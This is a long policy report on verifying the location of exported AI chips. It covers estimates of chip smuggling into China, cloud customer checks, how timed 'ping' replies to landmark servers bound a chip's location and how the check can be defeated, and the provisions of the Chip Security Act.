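# Verifying the location of exported AI chips: an option between export bans and cloud customer checks

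## What export bans and cloud customer checks each miss

Location verification is any method of confirming that an exported AI chip is in the area its export licence permits. AI chips are the specialised data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Many still reach Chinese users. Smugglers bring some in through other countries, and Chinese companies also rent chips that stay in Malaysia or Singapore. The usual proposals are to ban more exports or to make cloud companies check their customers. A third is location verification, which would allow chips to be sold abroad on condition that someone can check they stay where the licence permits.

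### What an export licence allows

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. For AI chips, it comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export control rules, decides on licence applications, keeps a blacklist of foreign organisations called the Entity List, and pursues violators. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant a ban.

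On 13 January 2026 the US Commerce Department moved one band of chips to case-by-case license review. These chips have a total processing performance (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology.

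The conditions cap shipments to China at half of equivalent US shipments and require the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The exporter must document who will use the chips, including anyone who will log in remotely. Applicants must also describe the physical security of the site that will hold the chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance with many of these conditions once the chips are in China.

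Very little trade followed. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), although The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed staff to approve sales faster. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company was apparently allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that this came a day after new US export rules,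 while Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) describes it as the company's own choice. According to the November reporting, BIS can still license H200 exports to China case by case, Blackwell is barred, and Nvidia is selling neither there.

All of this applies at the moment of sale. Afterwards, neither the exporter nor BIS can reliably tell who holds a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses on this gap. It recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most, while getting it onto the Entity List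 can take investigators years.

Inspections help, but smugglers have learned to deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group filled a site with dummy servers carrying the right labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. BIS has a small budget and old software, so it cannot send people to closely inspect every rack in South-East Asia.

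### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives the best current estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

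Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected schemes. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, and Epoch blended the two estimates.

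The two roughly agree, which is some comfort, but they involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of diversion, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10 percent or 80 percent, the total would be very different. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up roughly nine-tenths of the alleged chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Public reporting does not establish where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

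Earlier estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS researchers put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk projected forward from the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS dealer model.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, counted only documented purchases and shipments. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 540 chips, far fewer than Epoch's total. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low. It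 also identifies some of the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

Nvidia had maintained for some time that it had no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that Huang gave no quantity in that exchange, insisted that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections in which, Huang said, the company seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. The testimony settles whether smuggling happens but does not narrow Epoch's range.

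### Renting instead of smuggling

None of those estimates covers remote access, which is the use of chips in another country over a network. Epoch leaves it out because current export rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on use. Senators tend to mention it together with smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, calls reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "unacceptable", though much of that use is probably legal.

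Cloud know-your-customer (KYC) checks are aimed at this route. They require cloud companies to establish who rents their computing power, much as banks must establish who opens an account. The United States came close to a general requirement of this kind but has not adopted one. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement these checks and to make the companies report foreign customers who were training large AI models. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

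The House has since passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS control cloud access as it controls shipments. Tang and Tran expect customer checks to follow once BIS uses that authority. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described export rules for cloud access as a possibility. The exception is the H200 licence, which already requires the exporter to disclose prospective remote users.

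Even a good KYC rule would miss some Chinese laboratories. A laboratory can rent through an intermediary that raises no suspicion, use a provider that US rules don't cover, or split one large job into many small rentals. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a customer could spread a job over about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny would have to drop tenfold to catch it, and university researchers and start-ups would then face extra logging. Making chips harder to rent would also make smuggled ones more attractive.

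### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose BIS licenses the export of 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. In case (a), the owner ships them to Shenzhen. In case (b), the owner leaves them in their racks and rents them to a Chinese laboratory.

| Tool | (a) Chips go to Shenzhen | (b) Chips stay, Chinese lab rents them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to China only | Illegal, but invisible without a tip-off or inspection | Generally lawful | No lost sale in Malaysia |
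| Ban on sales to Malaysia too | Prevents it | Prevents it | The whole sale, honest buyers included |
| Cloud KYC | Misses it | Catches it if the lab rents under its own name | Identity checks on cloud customers, perhaps usage logs |
| Location verification | Catches it once the chips answer from too far away or stop answering | Misses it | The owner reveals each chip's rough location |

Banning exports to Malaysia would give up about $25 million in revenue on 1,000 H100s, based on a case in Epoch's database involving about 10,000 of them for $250 million. The ban might still only move the problem, since the smuggler can buy chips in other countries and the laboratory can rent them there.

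Location verification works well in case (a) because the distances are large. The prototypes that Tang and Tran describe, which time a chip's reply to a message, are accurate to a few hundred miles, and Shenzhen is around 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. But the check works only on chips that are plugged in, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that it offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. By the time the check detects a diversion, the 1,000 chips may already be in China, and BIS can only stop the next 1,000. This makes location verification much more useful against a scheme that ships chips for months than against a one-off theft.

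If a customer in China rents chips in a data center abroad, location verification would correctly report every chip in its proper place. Not everyone considers such rentals a failure. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for them in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, published by CNAS. A cloud company meters what its customers use and can cut them off, which nobody can do to a server in Shenzhen. These controls only help if the cloud company knows who the customer is.

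### Where the middle path came from

Two reports from January 2024 argued for building part of export enforcement into the chip itself. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed two mechanisms. With "verification", a chip's user could prove a claim about a computation, such as the size of a training run, without handing over the data. With an "operating licence", the chip would run only while it held a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its key expired.

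CNAS thought most of the necessary parts already existed in chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. But these chips lacked protection against physical tampering by a rich and determined owner, which CNAS estimated would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years to develop. Ansari, drawing on the same research, adds another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry the feature. CNAS suggested using simple licences delivered by firmware update in the meantime, followed by chips that show visible signs of tampering, which occasional inspections could detect.

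RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* ten days later. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the report analyzes how attackers might defeat such features and how designers could protect them. It covers two mechanisms, offline licensing and the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a later paper co-written by a RAND researcher, describes offline licensing as a temporary password good for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new one. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed with only a limited group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot connect thousands of them to train a frontier model.

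Ansari reports that RAND observed the H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, which designers could adapt to enforce a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest design but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops the licensing idea into a more detailed firmware design meant for quick adoption.

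In return, as RAND's subtitle "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" indicates, chip companies would get exemptions from the two export categories that cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. In October 2023, BIS had asked for such proposals and raised the possibility of exempting chips with built-in limits on training large, dangerous models. CNAS similarly wanted the Commerce Department to promise access to export markets to companies that built the security features.

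Location verification does not meet the terms of that offer, because knowing where a chip is does not limit what it can train. The CNAS working paper of December 2024 spoke of a "third path" between blanket controls and intrusive surveillance, with location checks as its first example, but it proposed a more modest reward for them. Exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates would get a presumption of approval if the chips had secure location verification, and a presumption of denial if they did not. This would change the rules for countries that smugglers pass through and leave the ban on China in place. Location verification also needs no new hardware. CNAS cited an estimate that a version built entirely in software would cost less than $1 million.

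## How a timed reply shows where a chip is

Software alone can check a chip's location because signals take time to travel. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The method is usually called ping-based location verification, after the short "ping" messages engineers use to test network connections. Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, analyzed the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (April 2024), and later designs tend to start from their analysis.

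### Why GPS and internet addresses do not serve

GPS can place a receiver to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timed replies. But its signals are weak, and the walls and metal racks of a data centre block them. A GPS check would also rely on the chip to report its own position, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so the owner could feed the receiver false ones. IAPS mentions one team that did this for about $200, and another, at the University of Texas, that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. Researchers have designed receivers that resist false signals, but these need extra antennas or sensors, and an AI chip has little room for them.

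An internet address identifies a connection and doesn't prove where a machine is. Websites guess a visitor's country by looking up the address in a database, but anyone can send traffic through a machine in another country so that it appears to come from there. IAPS expects address checks to catch only careless smugglers.

### From a random number to a distance

A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details, drawing on interviews with seven professors. The owner first has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks, because most firewalls block unexpected messages. Each check then runs as follows:

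1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. Nobody can know the number in advance, so nobody can prepare the answer or reuse an old one. Google's tool for checking Nvidia chips already works with a fresh 32-byte number, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. This proof of identity is called attestation. An AI chip cannot usually handle the network traffic itself, so the ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server passes the signed answer on. The CPU must be able to relay signatures but not to make them.
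3. The landmark checks the signature and reads the elapsed time off its own clock. The chip's clock plays no part, so the owner gains nothing by changing it.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can only slow a reply down, so the quickest one is the best guide to distance.
5. The landmark turns that time into a greatest possible distance, and the verifier compares the result with the place on the licence.

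The landmark also has to prove its identity to the chip. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that ping times mean little unless each end can verify the other's identity.

The last step uses one formula:

**greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. In a vacuum, light covers about 300,000 km per second, which raises that limit to 150 km. A cautious verifier uses the vacuum figure because no signal can travel faster.

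Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. The essay *AI compute governance* puts this at under a millisecond, which is a guess. If a verifier subtracts too much for processing, the circle's radius will be 100 to 150 km too small for every excess millisecond, and the verifier may clear a chip that is outside the circle. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest possible signing time, or nothing.

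### Singapore, Hanoi and the nearest border

The table applies the formula to four replies, with processing time already taken off.

| Landmark | Reply time | Greatest distance (fibre to vacuum speed) | Distance from landmark to China | Can the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 to 300 km | roughly 2,000 km | No |
| Singapore | 25 ms | 2,500 to 3,750 km | roughly 2,000 km | Possibly |
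| Hanoi | 2 ms | 200 to 300 km | roughly 140 km | Possibly |
| Hanoi | 0.5 ms | 50 to 75 km | roughly 140 km | No |

The 2 ms reply to Singapore rules out China by a wide margin. It doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because parts of Malaysia and Indonesia lie well inside the circle.

The 25 ms reply doesn't show whether the chip is in China or in Singapore behind a slow connection. Delay is a poor guide to distance when traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times farther away. A quick reply can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is somewhere else.

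For a chip in Hanoi, the same 2 ms reply would not show that the chip is outside China, because the Chinese border is too near. A landmark could show this only if it were close enough to the chip to get a reply in under a millisecond.

IAPS ran a similar calculation on real network measurements, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. A message from Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and outside China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which raises the limit to 4,848 km, so the chip fails the check. If the calculation uses vacuum speed instead, the Tokyo limit grows to about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China, so an honest owner in Tokyo would also fail. After trying real ping times, IAPS thought chips with honest owners might fail this stricter test in more than half of cases.

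The remedy is to put landmarks near the chips. How near depends on the distance to the border. Signals in fibre move at two-thirds of the vacuum speed, so a verifier who assumes vacuum speed overstates the distance by half even if the cable runs straight. Cables rarely run straight, which adds to the error. IAPS describes a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. With a detour like that, the formula puts a chip at 2.2 times its real distance. A landmark therefore has to be less than half as far from the chip as from the border. A landmark in Hanoi would work for chips within about 60 km, and one in Singapore for chips within about 900 km, which includes Kuala Lumpur.

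This method is awkward to use in South Korea because China and North Korea are so close. According to *AI compute governance*, a landmark in Seoul would need an answer within 2.6 ms to rule out China, 390 km away across the Yellow Sea, and within 0.25 ms to rule out North Korea. A round trip between Microsoft's two South Korean data-centre regions takes 10 ms, so a landmark at the northern site could not confirm that a chip at the southern site was outside either country. The southern site would need its own landmark.

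IAPS proposes only several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In Eastern Europe, East Asia and parts of South-East Asia, it expects each landmark to cover only one large city or subregion. It estimates a total of several dozen at most. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates fewer than 500, but for good accuracy anywhere in the world, which is harder than ruling out a few countries. Several dozen looks optimistic for a verifier who wants to use the strict test near China, given the failure rate at vacuum speed.

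### How well it has worked

Network researchers have located internet devices by delay for about twenty years. The design document cites a European project that located devices to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and an American one that did about as well with 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks are very dense. To get these results, the landmarks often ping one another to learn how delay usually relates to distance, then set a maximum distance for each delay that holds for about 95 percent of the measurements. This gives a much smaller circle than the speed of light does, but it is a statistical estimate, and an unusually good connection can make it wrong. IAPS also points out that most of this work assumed a cloud company secretly moving customers' data somewhere cheaper, and state-backed smugglers would try harder to avoid detection.

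Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented AI chips. They first timed messages between a machine in Sofia and 30 public measuring points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. They then used far more measuring points and sent the messages towards the machine instead. With 168 usable points, they placed a server holding an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They placed an older V100, whose nearest measuring point was farther away, within 270 km. The tests on the B200 and V100 both rejected all 11 false locations.

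The improvement from 3,168 km to 44 km is good evidence that landmark placement matters most. But the false locations in the Sofia test, the only ones Alpay and Alpay list, were mostly on other continents, so rejecting them is little evidence of how well the method would work for a chip near a border. In the B200 test, the server answered the timed messages without any signature from the chip.

A prototype on Nvidia's H100 used the chip's own attestation. A small team of data-centre security experts built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmarks ran on Google's ordinary cloud service. A verifier may therefore be able to rent a landmark network instead of building one. The Transformer article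 does not name the builders or give a measured error.

Claims about the method's general accuracy vary. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50. Both groups support the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. The 60-mile figure nearly matches the 100 km in the European research, so it probably comes from there and not from the H100. Until someone publishes measurements, Tang and Tran's figure of a few hundred miles is safer to plan with, but it is too coarse to confirm that a chip is in northern Vietnam.

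Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary", which seems fair, but it shows that a chip already on the market can answer a signed ping. Nvidia has since built optional software that estimates location from the same kind of reply delay, as Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports.

### What a firmware update can do

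The H100 already has a secret key on the silicon and a security processor that can sign with it, which is most of what the ping needs. A firmware update would have to add a program to communicate with the landmarks and a narrow interface between that program and the key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist who once worked on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think this would be much work for Nvidia. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also distinguishes delay-based checks, which can use functions already on the chip, from other mechanisms that may need years of research.

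Estimates of the time required vary widely. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald include the ping among measures that would take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. Some of the gap may arise because the estimates assume different levels of security, since a treaty between rival states needs a stronger check than an export licence does.

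An update could in principle reach chips that Nvidia has already sold. But a smuggler has no reason to install it, and an owner who has installed it might try to reinstall the older version. The H100 appears to have some protection against that, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that this protection is probably too weak and that new chips may be necessary.

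New hardware would also help where software can't. Firmware cannot give a finished chip the tamper protection that CNAS found missing, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for that protection to hold even against states. Placing the CPU and the AI chip in one package, as some newer products do, limits how far apart the two can be. For chips near borders, the design document suggests adding antennas for authenticated satellite signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system. *5G CATS* (2026) describes ping-based checks as the state of the art and proposes a dedicated chip that uses 5G mobile networks. Unlike a ping, which only provides information, this chip can act against a device in the wrong place.

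### Weak points and countermeasures

The check works only if no other device can sign with the chip's key. If someone steals the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. One countermeasure is better tamper protection. Another, which Tee and Happel propose, is to recognise the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key.

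A program makes different parts of the chip race to update a counter. The order in which they finish varies from chip to chip, and a new starting number produces a new pattern, so an answer recorded for one starting number won't work for another. The manufacturer would record each chip's patterns before sale, and the verifier would later ask for one of them at random. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised that to 100 percent.

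Twenty-four chips is a small sample when one export licence might cover a thousand, and Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the patterns survive ageing, transport and temperature changes. The bigger difficulty is that one run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km at fibre speed, far more than the 2 ms that cleared the chip in Singapore. The fingerprint could be used occasionally to confirm that the key is still in the right chip, but it isn't ready to replace the signature in a timed ping.

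Landmarks are ordinary servers, and an intruder who controls one can report false times. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Verifiers can secure the servers, keep them out of restricted countries, and spread them across several operators. They can also use calculations that tolerate some bad readings, which can occur even without an intruder. One of Alpay and Alpay's 169 measuring points returned a physically impossible time, and they discarded it. For export checks, the simplest safeguard is to require quick replies to at least two independent landmarks, because otherwise one server reporting false times could clear any number of chips. This doubles the number of landmarks needed where they already have to be densest.

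Someone may also manipulate the network path between chip and landmark. Slowing the replies only makes the circle larger, so it can hide a chip's position but cannot make the chip look closer than it is. A deadline counters this by leaving a chip uncleared if it doesn't answer within a set number of milliseconds, whatever the reason. AI Frontiers adds that an implausibly wide range of possible locations is a warning sign. Faster-than-usual connections are more of a worry, because they can defeat a limit based on typical internet traffic. Basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, and nearby landmarks make that stricter limit workable for honest owners.

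A strict deadline produces false alarms, so the design document proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, and checking the route of the traffic before anyone opens an investigation. *AI compute governance* suggests also timing an ordinary ping to the chip's reported address and comparing that time with the signed reply's. Congestion slows both about equally, so a large gap would mean the signed reply came from somewhere farther away. Because the ordinary ping is unsigned, this comparison is better for identifying delays with an innocent cause than for catching someone determined to cheat.

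IAPS thinks a central register of chips would help against all of these attacks. If the register lists each chip's expected location, a smuggler has to imitate that particular place, and someone can investigate when a chip stops answering. But IAPS does not expect the method to work every time against an owner with money and skill. It expects pings to deter companies that are very averse to being caught, and probably also those, such as international shell companies, that are willing to spend money on cheating as long as nobody notices. A state that doesn't mind being discovered could get around the check, though IAPS expects it to pay more for its chips and to make occasional mistakes.

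## What the Chip Security Act would require and how the checks would be run

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of exporting AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster and six others. Senator Tom Cotton, also a Republican, leads the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The bill's sponsors have since rewritten it heavily. The table compares the original (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with the version Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

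| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What each chip needs | A mechanism that implements location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Reporting | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips that the mechanism cannot clear |
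| Later enhancements | The Commerce Secretary "shall" require those judged appropriate | The Secretary "may" require them |
| Chip registry | Optional, with data from licence holders | Optional, with data from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Freer exports for verified chips | Recommendations after about two years | First recommendations within 210 days |

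### A choice of methods

The Act's term for any accepted way of checking for diversion is "chip security mechanism". The 2026 text allows four kinds:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary trusts, that it can account for all its chips (the bill calls these "attestations", but they have nothing to do with a chip's cryptographic signature);
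- ping-based location verification;
- any other method or combination that the Secretary finds convincing.

BIS could therefore satisfy the Act without using pings. The bill's wording changed in stages. A July 2025 draft already listed audits and company statements, while a House Rules Committee text of August 2025 gave BIS a year but still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". Some accounts of the bill, including Avellar and Grunewald's from September 2026, still rely on the original wording.

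The 2026 text also narrows what the check has to establish. Under the 2025 reporting duty, a chip was in the wrong place if it had left the location on its licence. Under the 2026 text, it must have reached a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the Secretary names. Pings are well suited to this test because they can rule out a country more easily than they can confirm an address. But if a smuggler first moved 1,000 chips from Malaysia to Thailand, the mechanism would not have to detect the move until the chips reached an embargoed or named country.

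The new reporting duty is stronger in one respect than the 2025 version, under which a licence holder would have had nothing to report about a chip that didn't respond unless they received "credible information" about it. The 2026 text lets BIS require a report whenever the mechanism fails to clear a chip, after a reasonable time for repairs, but BIS doesn't have to include that duty in its rule.

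A small change in wording may matter more than the longer deadline. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman 2026). The June text requires them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress, so the Secretary could limit the requirements by recommending little.

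If the President signed the Act in late December 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Enhancements might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks this schedule is far too slow, but points out that these dates are deadlines and the Commerce Department could move faster. The sponsors dropped two subjects that the 2025 text told the Secretary to study: checking what a chip is computing, and changing how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally.

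To waive the requirements, the Secretary would have to find that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to show that existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. This test is demanding as written, but the Secretary would decide whether the facts meet it.

The Act's clause on freer exports is the most relevant to whether location verification could replace bans. It requires the Secretary's first report to include any recommendations for allowing verified chips to be exported to more countries. In the 2025 text, these recommendations covered only chips with the later, more advanced mechanisms, but the 2026 text also includes chips with the basic ones. Neither version requires BIS to loosen export controls. Exporters would have to accept the checks within a year and might not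 get looser controls in return, so for now the Act would add checks on top of the bans.

### Progress through Congress

The committee voted 42 to 0 for the Act in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). By mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

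On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China, presumably including the Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes the bills as measures that committee members "want included" in the defence package. Rehman had written in November that the final text was due in December. Until it appears, neither the Act's inclusion nor its exact wording is certain.

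### How a regulator could check

In its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, judged the possible methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The last column below gives CSET's verdicts, and the "effectiveness" column gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings.

| Method | What it can catch | How it fails | Effectiveness | Meets CSET's criteria? |
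|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips missing from a site | Dummy servers, false labels | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | The same, for less money | Staged or AI-generated footage | Medium | No |
| Random return request | Chips the owner cannot produce quickly | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High | No |
| Pings | Running chips that answer from too far away, or chips that fall silent | Stolen keys, corrupted landmarks, chips in transit | High | Yes |
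| Export paperwork | Direct sales to banned buyers | Forgery, shell companies | Low | Not rated |

**On-site inspections.** The company first sends the inspector its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector then compares a random sample of chips with the list. BIS often lacks a good list of its own, because its files show what exporters shipped to a customer over time, which may differ from what the customer has now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres in its "validated end user" programme must keep them and report twice a year.

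A check of labels can miss deception like the dummy servers and fake law-firm assistant in the alleged Super Micro fraud. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials against the names sent in advance, look for tampered stickers, and test whether the machines run. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip sign a message with its secret key, which a replica cannot do. Inspectors could also do this in data centres with no outside network connection, which CAIS Action Fund cites as a reason to allow audits.

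Rehman objects to the Act's call for "periodic" inspections, arguing that they should be random or at very short notice so that owners cannot move the evidence first. The Act's wording allows BIS to include surprise visits in its rule, and BIS should do so. But surprise visits would not expose dummies that sit in the racks all year, so inspectors would still need to switch the machines on.

**Company statements** suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad, because the Act requires continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. They cost little, but they depend on the company's own records and honesty. They would also probably fall short of CSET's standard. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with the report's co-author Jacob Feldgoise, lists inventory management tools among the methods that fell short on security.

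**Video inspections.** An auditor can inspect a site remotely through fixed cameras or by directing an employee who carries a camera. A live deepfake could replace either feed. To make that harder, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a newly issued code or open a particular rack, and fixed cameras can film one another. Avellar and Grunewald compare this with the surveillance of nuclear material, but note that inspectors who concentrated on individual facilities missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Cameras in a licensed data centre would likewise miss chips kept at another site.

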